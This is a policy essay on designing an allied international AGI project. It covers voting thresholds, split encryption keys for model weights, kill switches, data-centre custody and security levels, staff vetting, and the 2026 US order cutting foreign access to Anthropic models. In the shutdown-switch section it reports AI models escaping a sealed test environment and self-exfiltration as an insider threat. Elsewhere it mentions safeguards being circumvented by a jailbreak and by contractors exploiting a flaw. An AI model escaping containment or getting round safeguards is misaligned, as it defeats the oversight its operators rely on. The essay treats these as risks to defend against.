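#### What it would cost to restore the check

Other governments can bring the American share back under two thirds by buying some of the 23 points. The 52 American votes are exactly two thirds of 78, so total votes have to exceed 78. If the 10 points carry votes, the total starts at 77 and countries must buy just over 1 point; otherwise it starts at 67 and they must buy just over 11. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project's equity were worth that much, 1 point would cost about $10 billion and 11 points about $110 billion.

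Buying the minimum would achieve very little, because the United States would need only a fraction of an outside vote, which any founder could supply. For each further point that countries buy, the United States needs another two thirds of a vote. Even if they bought all 23 points and the 10 didn't vote, the United States would need only 8 outside votes, which five founders with equal shares could provide.

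It also matters which countries buy. If the buyer always votes with the United States, the two together still have more than two thirds of the votes, however many points it buys, so the purchase wouldn't help the other members. Under the draft, companies get no votes, but it is unclear whether a state-owned investment fund, such as the Emirates' Mubadala, counts as a company or as the government that owns it.

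Independent-minded allies therefore need to buy early and agree in advance how they will vote. They may not get the chance to buy early, because the timing and price of sales are ordinary decisions. Washington could offer the first points when only companies had the money ready.

#### The missing count of founders

Whenever the United States passes the vote test alone, the only remaining check is the number of founders that agree. Six of the nine must do so, which means the United States needs five others and can proceed if three refuse. This limits Washington, but not severely. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which were all among the first to sign the San Francisco Declaration, would need just one more founder. The three that refused could include the Netherlands and Germany, even though the project depends on their industries.

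The count of founders appears in Forethought's summary and detailed proposal, but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. The omission is probably an oversight, but the treaty is the text that would bind governments. Under the current draft, if companies held the 23 points, the United States alone could choose the developer, release the weights and reject China's application. It could also amend the treaty alone to remove any protection its partners still had.

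Other international bodies often require decisions to have the support of both a set share of the votes and a set number of members. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, can amend its rules only with the support of three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes. An American negotiator could hardly call such a test unworkable, so partners should insist that the treaty include it. They should be especially firm about requiring it for amendments, since whoever controls amendments can change every other rule.

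### Repairing the vote test

The simplest fix is to define two thirds as a share of all 100 points, whether or not their holders can vote. The United States would then always need 14.67 votes from others. But if companies held the 23 points and the 10 carried no votes, only the founders' 15 votes would remain, and the United States would need nearly all of them. Almost every founder would therefore have a veto, and decisions on all nine subjects would require near unanimity.

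A rule that the United States needs a certain number of votes from other members is easier to adjust. Intelsat's early rules worked this way, but new members could supply the votes in place of the original allies. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring at least half of the 15 points that the other founders hold. If those founders held equal shares, the United States would need the support of four of the eight, no matter who bought the remaining equity. The founders would have to keep their points, though, or agree on what happens when one sells.

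A cap on the American vote would be much harder for Washington to accept. Intelsat's permanent agreement, published by the United Nations (1981), divided any votes above its 40% cap equally among the other governors. If only the founders voted, the same rule would cut the United States from 77.6% to 40% and give each other founder 7.5%. The United States would then need four partners for a major decision and two for an ordinary one, and the others could outvote it on ordinary decisions. A cap that applied only to major decisions would preserve American control of ordinary ones. If the cap were 50%, the United States would need three partners for a major decision.

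Anyone copying Intelsat's rule should leave out its second half, under which a substantive proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. That required near-agreement on Intelsat's board of about twenty, but on a board of nine it would let any six governors overrule the United States on any substantive proposal.

Separate classes of shares could give partners more votes without giving them more of the profits. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes this for a company open to investors and governments worldwide, using the example of three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. In Forethought's project, the allied founders' shares could carry three votes each and the American shares one, while all other equity carried none. The allies would then have 45 votes and the United States 52, or 53.6%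 of the total. The United States would still decide ordinary matters alone, but major ones would need the support of three allied founders, assuming equal holdings. Later investors might object to buying shares without votes, although companies would have no votes anyway.

Named vetoes are the strongest protection for whoever holds them. The treaty would list the countries whose consent a decision needed, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. But such vetoes also let one country block all the others. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) records that in June and again in September 2025, a single American vote defeated a resolution on the Middle East that the other 14 members supported. If each of the eight allies had such a veto over deployment, any of them could hold up a model to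 win an unrelated concession.

Named vetoes make more sense for irreversible steps that can safely wait, such as releasing model weights. For the rest of the list, requiring a certain share of the allied founders' votes looks like the best fix. Washington would keep its 52 points and its control of ordinary decisions, and later sales couldn't weaken the requirement.

### Who rules that a decision is major

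Even a well-designed vote test protects partners only if the project applies it. The draft treaty doesn't say who rules on whether a decision is major. If the members treated this as an ordinary matter, the United States would decide it alone. It could then avoid the partners' votes without breaking the treaty, for example by calling a large release a trial rather than a deployment, or by saying that handing weights to an American agency was not a release.

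The Security Council has had the opposite problem. Vetoes don't apply to procedural matters there, so members have argued over what is procedural. In a 1945 statement reproduced in the UN's record of the Council's practice, the four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference declared that a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. A permanent member could thus cast a "double veto", using the first veto to make a matter substantive and the second to defeat it. The Soviet Union did so in 1948 in a debate about Czechoslovakia. In 1950 the Council's president got around a double veto by ruling that a matter was procedural, but the president's right to do this remained in dispute.

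At Intelsat, the chairman of the board ruled on which voting rule applied, and two thirds of the governors present could overturn the ruling, with one vote each. In the assembly of member countries, a simple majority decided, also with one vote each. Using equal votes for this question alone stopped the largest investor from deciding which rule applied to it. But if an AI project adopted the board's procedure and the United States chose the chairman, six of the nine governors would have to oppose a ruling to overturn it.

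Partners would be better protected if a decision counted as major whenever three founders said so, unless six founders voted within a few days that it wasn't. This rule could be abused too, since three governments might object to every budget to gain leverage. The treaty could limit how often each founder may object, or exclude routine spending. It could also require the chairman to announce every proposed decision and its classification in advance, because partners can't object to decisions they haven't heard about. If Washington starts to announce decisions only after carrying them out, or describes more and more releases as tests, the partners' votes are already losing their value.

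### Deadlock when time is short

Getting more members to agree takes time, and delay could harm an AI project more than it harmed Intelsat. Intelsat's early rules eased some of the voting requirements after 60 days. In AI, a 60-day deadlock would use up more than a quarter of the average American lead over Chinese developers. If algorithms became 100,000 times as efficient in a year, as in Forethought's scenario, and improved at a steady rate, they would become more than six times as efficient in 60 days. The members might then be voting on a model that was already out of date.

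A shorter deadline would help, but the side that benefits when it expires has a reason to stall. If fewer allied votes were required after a week, Washington could wait out the week. A fairer rule would keep the voting requirement the same and bring heads of government into the talks when the deadline passed.

The founders can avoid some emergency votes by agreeing on conditions in advance. For example, they might let developers deploy any model that passes certain safety tests and resembles one already in use. Members would then vote only on other models. This would suit routine upgrades but be less useful for models with new abilities, because those are the models for which the tests are most likely to be incomplete and members are most likely to disagree.

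Founders could also make it easier to stop a deployment than to start one. Any three of them might be able to suspend a deployment for two weeks, and it would then resume unless a larger number voted to extend the suspension. A mistaken suspension would delay the deployment by two weeks at most, as long as the same founders couldn't repeat it immediately, while a mistaken deployment might be impossible to undo. But a two-week delay could itself be dangerous, for example if a hostile government were attacking members' computer networks and the new model could defend them. The treaty could allow defensive use at once, for a limited time and with a full report to every founder.

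An emergency clause like this would be the easiest part of the treaty to misuse, because a government that wants to deploy a model can usually point to some threat. But without the clause, an American president who believed the country was in danger would probably ignore the vote. The partners would then have to rely on physical control of the machines.

How much weight to give fast decisions depends on how quickly AI improves. In a note to *An international project to develop AGI*, the author considers it more likely than before that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted. If so, the project could take weeks over a major decision without losing much, and the case for requiring broad allied consent would be stronger. This change of view has also made the author more hesitant about having an international project at all.

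## Placing the data centres and guarding the model weights

Physical custody of the chips and model weights may matter more than a share of the votes, because whoever holds them can ignore the result of a vote. If the allies voted against deploying a model whose weights were in an American data centre under American guard, a president who thought the decision foolish could run the model anyway. The allies could not shut down the hardware and would have no copy of the weights.

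Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have American security agencies run their physical, cyber and personnel security. He considered spreading them over several countries but thought this would cost more, make secrets harder to protect and give monitors more places to watch. Rivals would also find it harder to believe that no secret training run was under way. These are good practical reasons, but the plan gives allies no physical means of making the United States keep its promises.

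Forethought proposes putting half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought says the purpose is to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

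The draft treaty would place half the computing power outside the United States, but it would let a single ally host all of that half, and it omits the switches and the divided weights. Partners who want these protections would have to get them written into the binding treaty.

### How to split a key

Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to divide a secret so that no single holder can use it. Suppose the secret is the number 7. Someone hides it in the line 7 + 3x and gives three parties the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can recover the secret. The holders of 10 and 13 see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The holders of 10 and 16 can do the same, because a rise of 6 over two steps is also 3 per step.

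Someone who holds only the 10 learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can start anywhere. For example, 4 + 6x and 9 + x both pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, so someone with a single value learns nothing at all.

Two points fix a line, but a more complicated curve needs more points. If the rule required six of the nine founders, the curve would include powers of x up to the fifth. Because a model's weights take up so much storage, the project would probably encrypt them with one short key and split only the key.

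The United States would then hold one of the nine shares of the key, despite having 52% of the votes. It would need five other founders to unlock the weights, while the other eight could unlock them without it. If four founders lost their shares or refused to use them, nobody could unlock the weights. The founders would also have to create the key jointly, since anyone who generated it alone could keep a copy.

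An attacker who holds too few shares of a split key can't work out the key, however skilled they are, because those shares don't contain enough information. The encryption of the weights is less certain to hold. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break certain encryption standards, including some that protect national security information. The project would have to avoid those standards and be ready to replace others. Even then, a thief who had already copied the encrypted file could keep it until someone found a way to decrypt it.

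### Copying the weights while they are in use

Split keys protect weights in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to train or run a model, and whoever controls the chips may be able to copy the weights then. Training changes the weights constantly for weeks or months, and six governments can't approve every step, so in practice they would unlock the weights once and leave them unlocked. Forethought fears a seizure just after AGI is created, when the weights would be unlocked.

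Secure hardware might close this gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from the leading developers, describes the necessary chips, which would decrypt data only inside themselves, deny the host computer access to their memory, run only approved code and resist tampering.

Chips on sale today don't fully protect the model weights they hold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and commercial makers don't promise protection against physical attacks. For shared custody, the lack of physical protection is the most serious gap, because the host owns the building and can open the machines. Current hardware also doesn't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, lets the AI chip protect its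 own memory without trusting the main processor. But such features take years to develop, so the founders would have to order them long before they built anything.

Even with better chips, the partners would still depend on whoever designed them. If the designer were Nvidia, an American company, the US government could press it to build in a backdoor. Partners could reduce this risk by taking apart randomly chosen chips from each delivery, though they might miss a well-hidden backdoor.

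The split key may be more useful to the partners for guaranteeing their own access to the weights than for keeping others out. If the project stored an up-to-date encrypted copy of the weights outside the United States, six of the other eight founders could unlock it after an American seizure and run it on their half of the machines. The United States would probably still move ahead, since it has far more chips at home, but it would not have a monopoly and so would have less to gain from breaking the treaty. To keep the copy up to date, a project that improved its models quickly might need to deposit a new one every week.

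### Shutdown switches

A kill switch could be a circuit breaker in the data centre or a command sent from abroad. A host country that controls the site can rewire the breaker or block the command.

Belfield describes a chip feature called remote enforcement that would be harder to defeat. A small processor on each chip needs a regularly renewed certificate, signed by someone elsewhere, and without it the chip slows down or stops. Cutting the chip's connection doesn't help the host, because the certificate would then lapse. He also describes multiparty control, in which chips begin a training run only after every party has signed. Engineers had begun developing such features when he wrote in 2024, and he thought coming generations of chips could include them.

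Even a perfect shutdown switch would affect only the project's own machines, and most American computing power would presumably remain outside the project. The switch would therefore be effective only if the weights were kept solely on the project's machines. If American officials had copied the weights to a commercial data centre, they could run the model there after the allies shut the project's machines down.

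The switches could also be used for blackmail. Forethought's proposal gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to them but doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. If so, New Zealand, for example, could stop the project over a dispute about dairy tariffs. Every founder would then in effect have a veto over the ordinary decisions that the voting rules leave to the United States, which would therefore be unlikely to sign.

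A certificate that lasted a week and needed seven of the nine founders' signatures would be a reasonable compromise. It would take at least three founders to stop the machines by withholding their signatures. The founders might require the certificate only for training and testing new models, so that a political quarrel didn't cut off hospitals or banks already using an older one. The signing keys would need careful protection, because an attacker who destroyed three could halt the project, and one who stole seven could keep it running against the founders' wishes.

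The United States has its own reason to want a switch that works, because a model that tried to copy itself out of the project would threaten it as well as the other founders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's attempt to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, but their draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for it.

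### One site or many

The risk of theft rises with the number of sites that hold usable weights. If each site had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across nine sites would be about 17%. Sites that stored only a share of the key would add much less risk, because a thief would need six shares and the encrypted weights.

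Thiergart and colleagues would keep usable weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, and physically limit how fast data could leave. If a model's weights filled 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which would give guards time to notice.

But this limit would also obstruct training across several sites, which have to exchange large updates. Under the draft, anything too big for the connection would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that distant sites might exchange updates by drive once a day for some kinds of training, though they call the idea speculative. They don't know whether a long-distance connection can be secured against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. If it can't, training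 across countries may be impractical.

Spreading the work also slows training. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the machines were in separate places. At that rate, a three-month run would take between five and seven months, and the delay would use up roughly a third to a half of the average American lead over China. Frontier models are much larger and methods have improved since 2022, so their slowdown could be quite different.

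A project that followed Forethought's half-and-half rule would therefore probably give different jobs to different sites, most obviously by training models in the United States and running the finished ones elsewhere. This would satisfy the rule, but the US government would have every new model first, perhaps months before a copy left the country. Partners who care about custody of the weights should negotiate over where training happens as well as how many chips each country gets.

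The eight allies could ask for every second large training run to take place outside the United States. But if they divided their half of the project's computing power equally, each would host about 6% of the total, too little to train the next leading model. They would have to put most of their half in one country, such as Canada, which has cheap electricity. The other seven would then depend on Canada much as they had feared depending on the United States, though Canada, with fewer chips of its own, could make less use of a stolen model.

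### The five security levels

Whoever hosts the machines will have to keep other governments out of them. The most common measure of security comes from a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which ranks developers' defences by the attackers they could probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack.

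| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Thiergart and colleagues compare the kind of attack that SL5 must withstand to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, spending several years and up to $1 billion. An AGI project run by nine governments would almost certainly attract such an attack.

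Developers are far from that level. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3. On 5 December 2026, Mehta described a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, gave a similar judgement on the record.

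Anonymous ratings deserve some caution, but the companies' own statements and recent break-ins support them. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. In May 2025 it had already excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, and by any insider working for a state, from the security standard it applied to its most capable models. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI.

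The Hacktron case also shows a weakness in the scale, which assumes that small groups have modest abilities. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that AI had removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state hackers once had over individuals. Defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may therefore be inadequate now.

Companies have begun to respond. Since April, Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These steps help, but SL5 requires different buildings, chips and working habits. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security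 Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. If the project began training before then, a determined government could probably steal the weights its founders were sharing.

The measures that keep Chinese spies out can also keep allied inspectors out. The RAND levels measure protection against theft, but allies also worry about what the United States might do as host. American guards at an isolated site could refuse entry to a Dutch engineer for sound security reasons or to hide something, and partners outside could not tell which. The treaty would need to give partners their own cleared staff inside each site from the first day, rather than a right to request visits.

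### Clearing foreign staff

Klaus Fuchs, the German-born atomic spy, joined the Manhattan Project with the British team. The Americans largely relied on Britain's vetting, and British officials had cleared him despite receiving reports of his communist past. His job gave him legitimate access to much of what he passed on. He did not confess until 1950.

According to Belfield, many government facilities require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country. Requiring birth in Britain or America would have kept the German-born spy Klaus Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but not the American spies. An AI project with the same rule would lose many immigrants who already work at American companies. It would also find it harder to recruit researchers from allied countries, even though recruiting them is one reason to include allies.

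Vetting covers more than nationality. Belfield lists questions about money, drug use and sexual preferences, restrictions on foreign travel, and checks for close friends or relatives whom a hostile state could threaten. Staff may work in cramped rooms without windows, personal devices or ordinary messaging tools. He expects such rules to make recruitment harder and research slower, and doubts that companies would adopt them voluntarily. In the United States, an employer generally can't turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it.

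Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for companies. People in the top tiers and their referees would go through verified interviews, and anyone whose access ended could face restrictions on later employment. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the strongest feasible private substitute for a government clearance, but aren't sure it would be enough. Governments would run an international project, so it could use their own clearances.

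Nine governments would then have to trust one another's security checks. The Five Eyes members have long done this, but Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are outside that group, so Washington might offer their citizens only the less sensitive jobs. Instead, each founder could clear its own people and give the others the right to see the evidence and object. Under that rule, an American official might have asked about the reports on Fuchs that the British had discounted.

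Security clearances can't do much about what people remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some methods for improving AI can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen, whereas someone has to copy a file to take the weights. The United States may therefore want to limit what foreign engineers learn. Its allies will want their engineers to learn more, because a researcher who comes home with that knowledge would help them rebuild if the project broke down. Britain's experience after 1946 suggests that the allies should insist on research posts as well as places for inspectors.

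Thiergart and colleagues would also require two people to authorise any critical operation on the weights, and would let nobody be alone in the most secure areas. An international project could add that the two must come from different countries. A spy would then need an accomplice from another country, as would an American official who wanted to copy the weights secretly. The rule would add little burden, so the allies would have reason to question an American refusal to adopt it.

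### Signs that custody is failing

Electricity use is one of the few things partners could measure without seeing any secrets. By Belfield's estimates, 100 megawatts would supply about 100,000 H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a week, slightly more than the training of GPT-4 took. A week of unexplained use on that scale could therefore conceal a substantial training run. But 100 megawatts would be only 2% of the electricity used by a 5-gigawatt cluster, and cooling or faulty meters might explain a difference that small. Partners would need their own meters and a log of every large job. They should worry most about a gap between the two that persists after the host has explained it.

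A refused inspection is easier to notice. One postponement may mean nothing, especially during a security alert. It is more serious if the host keeps changing the date, limits visits to certain rooms, or replaces the allied staff in the control room with people who report to its own agencies. Cancelled tests of the shutdown system deserve the same suspicion, since a switch left untested for a year may no longer work. The founders could agree to test the system every month on a small group of chips chosen by an ally.

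Other signs would show up in routine records. More people might get permanent access to the weights, or "emergency" exceptions to the two-person rule might become common. The encrypted copies that the project owes its partners might arrive late, or fail to open in a test. New data centres might appear next to a project site but outside the treaty, with fast connections between them. These data centres would worry an ally most, because the host could run a copied model there, beyond the reach of any switch.

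The partners should also ask who discovers the problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. If a project's partners keep learning of its breaches from journalists or foreign intelligence services, either its own monitoring isn't working or the host isn't passing on what it finds.

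## Deciding who may use the models

The project would need separate rules on which governments, companies and people in each partner country could use a model, in what form and how soon, because paying for a model and voting on its release don't alone give a country the right to use it. In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners from two American models, and the months that followed are the best evidence of how far allies can rely on access without such rules.

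### Five levels of access

Belfield describes two routes to using the models, API access and a copy of the weights for a licensed national body. A government might also want to test models before their release, hold the weights without restrictions, or learn how the project built the models.

| Access | What the partner can do | What can leak | What the United States can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
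| API use | Send requests and build services on the answers | The partner's data, and the model's abilities if someone trains a rival on its answers | Everything, within hours |
| Early testing | Learn what a model can do before its release, and prepare | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Future tests, but not what the testers have learned |
| Licensed copy | Adapt the model for approved uses and run it at home | The weights | Updates, and the copy itself if its chips need American permission to run |
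| Full weights | Run or alter the model for any purpose | The weights, possibly with the safeguards removed | Updates and new chips |
| Research knowledge | Build and repair models independently | Training methods, even in conversation | Future contact, but not what researchers remember |

API access creates risks for both the user and the provider. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30 days' retention of customer data for that model so that it could investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that used the model on those terms would have left a month of its requests with an American company. The provider's main risk is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers.

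A government that tests a model early learns about it but gains no right to use it afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tried to break through Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model. Three days after the release, all users lost access to it, including those in Britain.

A licensed copy of the model would protect a partner much better during a dispute with Washington, and users would get faster answers because the model would run nearby. Belfield compares such copies to enriched uranium shipped to power stations, and suggests that an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the project, the transfer of copies and the licensed bodies.

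Comparing licensed copies of a model to nuclear fuel makes the copies look safer than they are. Inspectors can measure nuclear fuel and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A power station also uses up its fuel and has to order more, which gives the supplier leverage. Because a model doesn't run out, a partner would want a copy and the United States would hesitate to send one.

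One compromise would be to give partners API access to the newest model and a licensed copy of an older one. But the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so a copy much older than that would be no better than a model partners could download for free. It might still appeal to governments that didn't want to run public services on a Chinese open-weight model. A newer copy would be more valuable to partners, but also to anyone who stole it.

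### The foreign-access ban of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations that defend computer networks. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

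The letter gave no details of the government's concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the explanation that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave afterwards. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards in a way that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

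Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few software flaws that weaker models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers had got the model to write code exploiting one flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also reports that Commerce Department testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after it added the filter.

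The company making these claims wanted its product back on sale. But if they are right, a software update could have achieved most of what the ban did, and a foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could have found the same flaws with a free Chinese model.

Neither account concerns anything an ally did. An American could have used the technique just as easily as a foreigner. The order singled out foreigners probably because export control was the quickest legal tool available, and it regulates what reaches foreigners. As long as the US government has no general power to license models, allied users are likely to be the first to lose access when it is worried about a model, whatever the reason.

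#### Britain's request

The British government spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's repost of the story, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

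That position was reasonable if the government thought the model unsafe for anyone abroad to use, since each exemption would have brought back some of the risk. It became harder to defend on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards (Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also covered the foreign employees of these "trusted partners". A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use a model that Britain's own cyber defenders could not.

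The shutdown affected other allies too. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the shutdown had direct implications for defence.

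The ban also strengthened the case for building AI at home, but it did not make countries more able to do so. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, less than the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected the leading training run of 2026 alone would cost.

#### Restoration, and what took longer

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. For comparison, a computing service with guaranteed availability of 99.9% can be down for less than nine hours a year.

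Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on when international partners could have the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only around September, after months of talks (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). By then Anthropic had a newer version, which ENISA did not have.

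The administration also found it could limit access without a legal order. In late June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the administration had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A partner excluded by such a request has even less to challenge than one excluded by an export order.

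### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute had depended on the goodwill of American companies for early access to their models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

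Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them, Politico reported on 24 September, citing an administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to the Reuters account carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An official gave a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies", quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

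The US government has some reason to test models first. If a model can find holes in American networks, the government will want to close them before more people learn what the model can do. But Britain has the same need to protect its own networks. Under the executive order of June 2026, US agencies get up to 30 days with a model before it goes to any organisation outside the government, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026). If the agencies used all 30 days and the company then released the model at once, British testers would get it on the same day as the public, including criminals. Testing in both countries at the same time would avoid this without delaying the release.

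On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had quickly reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. On 1 December the institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had run the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. Britain therefore still has unusually deep access to at least one company's models. The publication date doesn't show whether Britain had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

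Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had called any British strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The autumn's events only partly support him. Washington reversed its request within three weeks, perhaps because British testing is useful to it. But neither the request nor the reversal was based on a published rule. The White House had decided in August to keep its framework for vetting models secret, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, so an ally can't look up what priority it has for access.

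### The export-control powers

The June order was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein believes the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

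The letter's legal basis was weak in places. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

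Whether US export controls apply to a partner depends on what the partner receives. Model weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is an export, and giving them to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A model's answer might also count as an export if it contained the information needed to develop a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks.

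Export controls may not cover remote use of a model. The user sees the model's answers but not its weights, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

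A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted it a week later, so the court may never rule on the question. The legal doubts give allies little protection. Anthropic disagreed with the order but still complied within hours, as most companies would, and the House bill would make the government's power much clearer if Congress enacted it.

American law would still apply to a licensed copy abroad. Lutnick's letters refer to "reexport" and "in-country transfer" as well as export, so an approved agency in Japan might need the US government's permission to pass its copy to another Japanese agency.

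#### What a guarantee would need

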